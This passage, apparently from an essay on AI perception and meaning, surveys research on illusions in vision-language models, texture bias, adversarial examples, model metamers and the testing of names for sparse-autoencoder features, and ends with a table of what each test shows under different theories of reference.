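Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, used fake illusions to test whether models can tell actual features from apparent ones. In one genuine illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the fake version, the surrounding circles remain but the two circles really are unequal. GPT-4o answered correctly about both the actual and the apparent features for 75 per cent of the genuine illusions,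 but for only 14 per cent of their fake versions. Claude 3.5 did so for 61 per cent of the genuine illusions and none of the fakes. People's most common answers to the fake illusions were all correct. The models mostly answered the fakes as if they were the genuine illusions, so their high scores on the genuine ones had depended on recognising the figures.

Newer models do better in at least some respects. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time when asked about the physical facts. The illusory answers returned when the question was about appearance, even after the prompt had stated the truth. In the figures with contrasting greys and colours, when Sonnet's answers favoured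 one side, it was nearly always the side we would expect from human vision. These answers reversed when Watanabe reversed the backgrounds, so Sonnet wasn't just preferring the left or the right.

The models still answered from recognition on other figures. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, people see a triangle with no drawn edges. Watanabe turned the shapes that create it the wrong way, but both models reported a triangle in at least 90 per cent of their answers about these pictures. The study didn't repeat the fake-illusion test exactly, because its pictures with real differences in size or lightness lacked the misleading surroundings. It also had no human participants. Watanabe concludes that the models' answers about appearance might resemble human vision or reflect what they have learned about how people describe such figures.

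### Cats, textures and noise

Labels for objects have rival candidates too. In most photographs, cats have a characteristic shape and fur, and they often appear indoors. A network that labels such photographs correctly might be responding to any of these.

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image classifiers pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly named the shape, while standard networks mostly named the texture. Xiao and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks could identify many objects from the background alone and often changed their answers when the researchers swapped the background. Both experiments tested image classifiers of their time and showed that high scores on ordinary photographs could have come from texture or background cues.

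Adversarial examples are pictures altered slightly to change the label a network gives them. A researcher calculates how each pixel affects the score for some wrong label, then adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. The label changes, but people usually can't see any difference in the picture. Researchers can make a network more resistant to these changes by producing such pictures during training and teaching it to keep the original label.

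Model metamers show the opposite mismatch, because the network gives them the same label as a photograph that looks completely different to people. For *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one stage of processing, then adjusted the pixels of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Every later stage then gave nearly the same result too, and the researchers kept the picture only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

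About twenty people in each experiment sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. For ten standard networks, people recognised fewer of the metamers from later stages, and by the last stages they were close to guessing. Many of these pictures looked like noise to people, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the photographs. In ordinary photographs, looking like a cat to people and producing these activations mostly occurred together, but some metamers produced the activations without looking like a cat.

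Feather and colleagues ruled out some explanations for this. Networks trained without category labels also produced unrecognisable metamers. Training networks to rely less on texture didn't help. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still couldn't recognise some of those from late stages. One network's metamers were also often hard for other networks to recognise, which suggests that each network doesn't respond to some differences that other networks do respond to.

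An unrecognisable metamer shows that a network classifies some strange pictures as cats, but later work shows that it is a poor guide to what else the network classifies that way. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks remain unrecognisable. But pictures that match the activations of several networks at once can look natural, presumably because some noise that leaves one network's activations unchanged alters another's. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a different method to find pictures that a network treats alike. Other networks recognised these pictures much more easily than late-stage metamers, even though the pictures differed more from the original photographs than the metamers did.

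Kamao and colleagues instead gradually changed a natural picture until participants could tell it from the original. Participants were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its later ones, and the researchers concluded that the network matched human vision less well at the early stages. This doesn't necessarily contradict Feather and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different abilities. Feather and colleagues tested whether people could name a picture, while Kamao and colleagues tested whether people could distinguish it from another, which people can easily do even when they would call both pictures "cat".

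These unusual pictures practically never occur among ordinary photographs, so they would not affect the 3/*n* limit for those photographs. Whether the network is wrong to call them cats depends on what determines the label's reference, and the same is true of the sorter and orange chip O.

### Changing what happens inside the machine

A tester with access to a machine's internal states can change one of them while leaving the chip and the lamp alone. For example, the version of the sorter that divides each chip's ratio by a white tray's prints "orange" for O in daylight. If the tester replaces the stored value for the tray with 1, O's result rises from 1.44 to 1.8, above the boundary of 1.6, so the sorter should print "red". If it does, the label depends on that stored value. If it still prints "orange", the value may have no effect on the label, even if it has always changed with the lamp.

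Observing labels under different lamps wouldn't settle this as directly. But the experiment doesn't show what the stored value represents. In normal use, it could stand for the colour of the lamp or for the light coming from the tray. Covering the tray with yellow dust would distinguish the two, because the value would change while the lamp stayed the same. To interpret an internal state, the tester needs to make changes both inside and outside the machine.

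### Names for internal features

Researchers also name unlabelled parts of a network. A common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If a feature is active mainly on words about colour, a researcher might name it "colour words".

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common way to find and test such names. A program measures a feature's activity on short passages from 50,000 lines of web text and converts it to a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 receives five of the 20 passages with the highest activity and generates a possible explanation of what makes the feature active. Another language model uses only this explanation to predict the feature's activity on each word or part of a word in some passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between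 the predicted and actual activity.

A name can fit all the passages with the highest activity and still fail elsewhere, just as one can with the 111 typical chips. Suppose a feature has an activity of 10 and 9 on two uses of "red", 6 on "crimson", 4 on "orange", 3 on "pink" and 0 on three unrelated words. If we name it "the word red", we predict 10 for both uses of "red" and 0 for everything else. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.998 on the two uses of "red" and the three unrelated words, but it falls to 0.84 when we add "crimson", "orange" and "pink". The same name for the same feature can therefore score differently depending on whether the test includes words that make the feature moderately active.

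Early scores were mostly low. When Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, they applied it to all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2 and found over 1,000 explanations that scored at least 0.8, or roughly one neuron in 300. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which uses the same kind of correlation, argues that most of the variation in scores comes from how researchers set up the procedure. If so, we can't compare a score of 0.8 from one study with a score of 0.6 from another without knowing how each study obtained its score.

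*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) argues that the data for such tests contain shortcuts that can make the explanation itself unnecessary. It also measures how repeatable the predictions are. When the researchers scored the same explanations again on the same text, fewer than 10 per cent of the individual predictions were exactly the same, but the correlation between the old and new predictions was at least 0.995, so the overall pattern was very stable. This stability is not evidence that the name is right, because a wrong name would also lead to much the same predictions each time.

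Other tests go beyond passages that researchers have already collected. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) holds back 1,550 features from the explaining model's training, then tests the model's explanations of them. It also compares pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, which can separate candidates, as changing only the lamp does for the sorter.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests whether a feature's name fits the inputs that activate it and its effects on the text the network writes. In the first test, a language model writes examples that should activate the feature and neutral examples that shouldn't, and the name passes if the average activity is higher for the first group. This test is fairly easy to pass, even with a name that is too broad. If a feature responds only to "red" but is named "colour words", a few examples containing "red" could raise the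 average enough. In the second test, the researchers hold the feature's activity at a high value while the network writes text. Another model then uses only the name to pick out this text from text written with random features held high. Passing shows that the name describes some of the feature's effects, which studying its inputs alone could not show.

A feature's name also differs from the sorter's label because researchers choose it after the feature has formed, whereas people used the word "red" to train the sorter. On the usage view, the feature has therefore not inherited a reference from the name. If the name is wrong, the researchers, not the network, have made the mistake.

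### What the tests mean on each view

In the table, a system passes one of the first six tests if its labels agree with people's, allowing for human disagreement about borderline cases. It passes the last two if its internal states behave as the tester predicted.

| Test | Usage | Response to the world | Internal structure | Reference through people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary conditions | Pass: it applies the word well. Fail: it misapplies the word. | Pass: the human property remains a candidate, along with others. Fail: it makes errors or tracks another property. | Pass: its categories match, but its distances may not. Fail: some boundaries differ. | Pass: people can rely on it in such conditions. Fail: they should rely on it less. |
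| Changed light | Pass: it also applies the word well under new lamps. Fail: it misapplies the word there. | Pass: a surface property is more likely. Fail: light or sensor readings are more likely, unless its function makes these errors. | Pass: its colour categories are stable. Fail: they shift with the lamp. | Pass: people needn't control the lamp. Fail: they should. |
| Metamer pairs near a boundary | Pass: different sensors cause no misuse here. Fail: it misapplies the word to at least one item. | Pass: a property visible to people remains a candidate. Fail: it may track one they can't see. | Pass: it may still tell the pair apart. Fail: its structure differs from the human one here. | Pass: unusual pigments are less of a worry. Fail: people should check them. |
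| Borderline cases | Pass: it follows the community's varied use. Fail: there may be no error, since that use is unsettled. | Pass: the extensions nearly match. Fail: they may only overlap. | Pass: the category borders are similar. Fail: they differ slightly. | Pass: it suits existing practice. Fail: people can agree on a border of their own. |
| Changed texture or background | Pass: it applies the word to the right objects. Fail: it misapplies the word. | Pass: the cue is unlikely to be the reference. Fail: the cue remains a candidate. | Pass: it groups objects more as people do. Fail: it groups them by the wrong cue. | Pass: people can use it in new settings. Fail: they should keep to familiar ones. |
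| Adversarial examples and model metamers | Pass: it resists unusual misuse. Fail: it misapplies the word to rare pictures. | Pass: some rival candidates drop out. Fail: the extension includes odd pictures, unless its function makes these errors. | Pass: it ignores more of the differences that people ignore. Fail: its structure differs from theirs. | Pass: it is harder to fool. Fail: people need safeguards against deliberate tampering. |
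| Changed internal states | Pass or fail: the word's history, and so its reference, is the same. | Pass: the state helps produce the label. Fail: it may only accompany the real cause. | Pass: the system uses this part of its structure. Fail: this part may be idle. | Pass: engineers know what to repair. Fail: they should look elsewhere. |
| Predicting a feature's activity from its name | Pass: the researchers' description fits. Fail: their description is wrong. | Pass: the feature may represent what the name describes. Fail: it probably represents something else, if anything. | Pass: its place among other features is still unknown. Fail: the name is a poor guide to that place. | Pass: people can use the name to monitor the network. Fail: the name may mislead them. |
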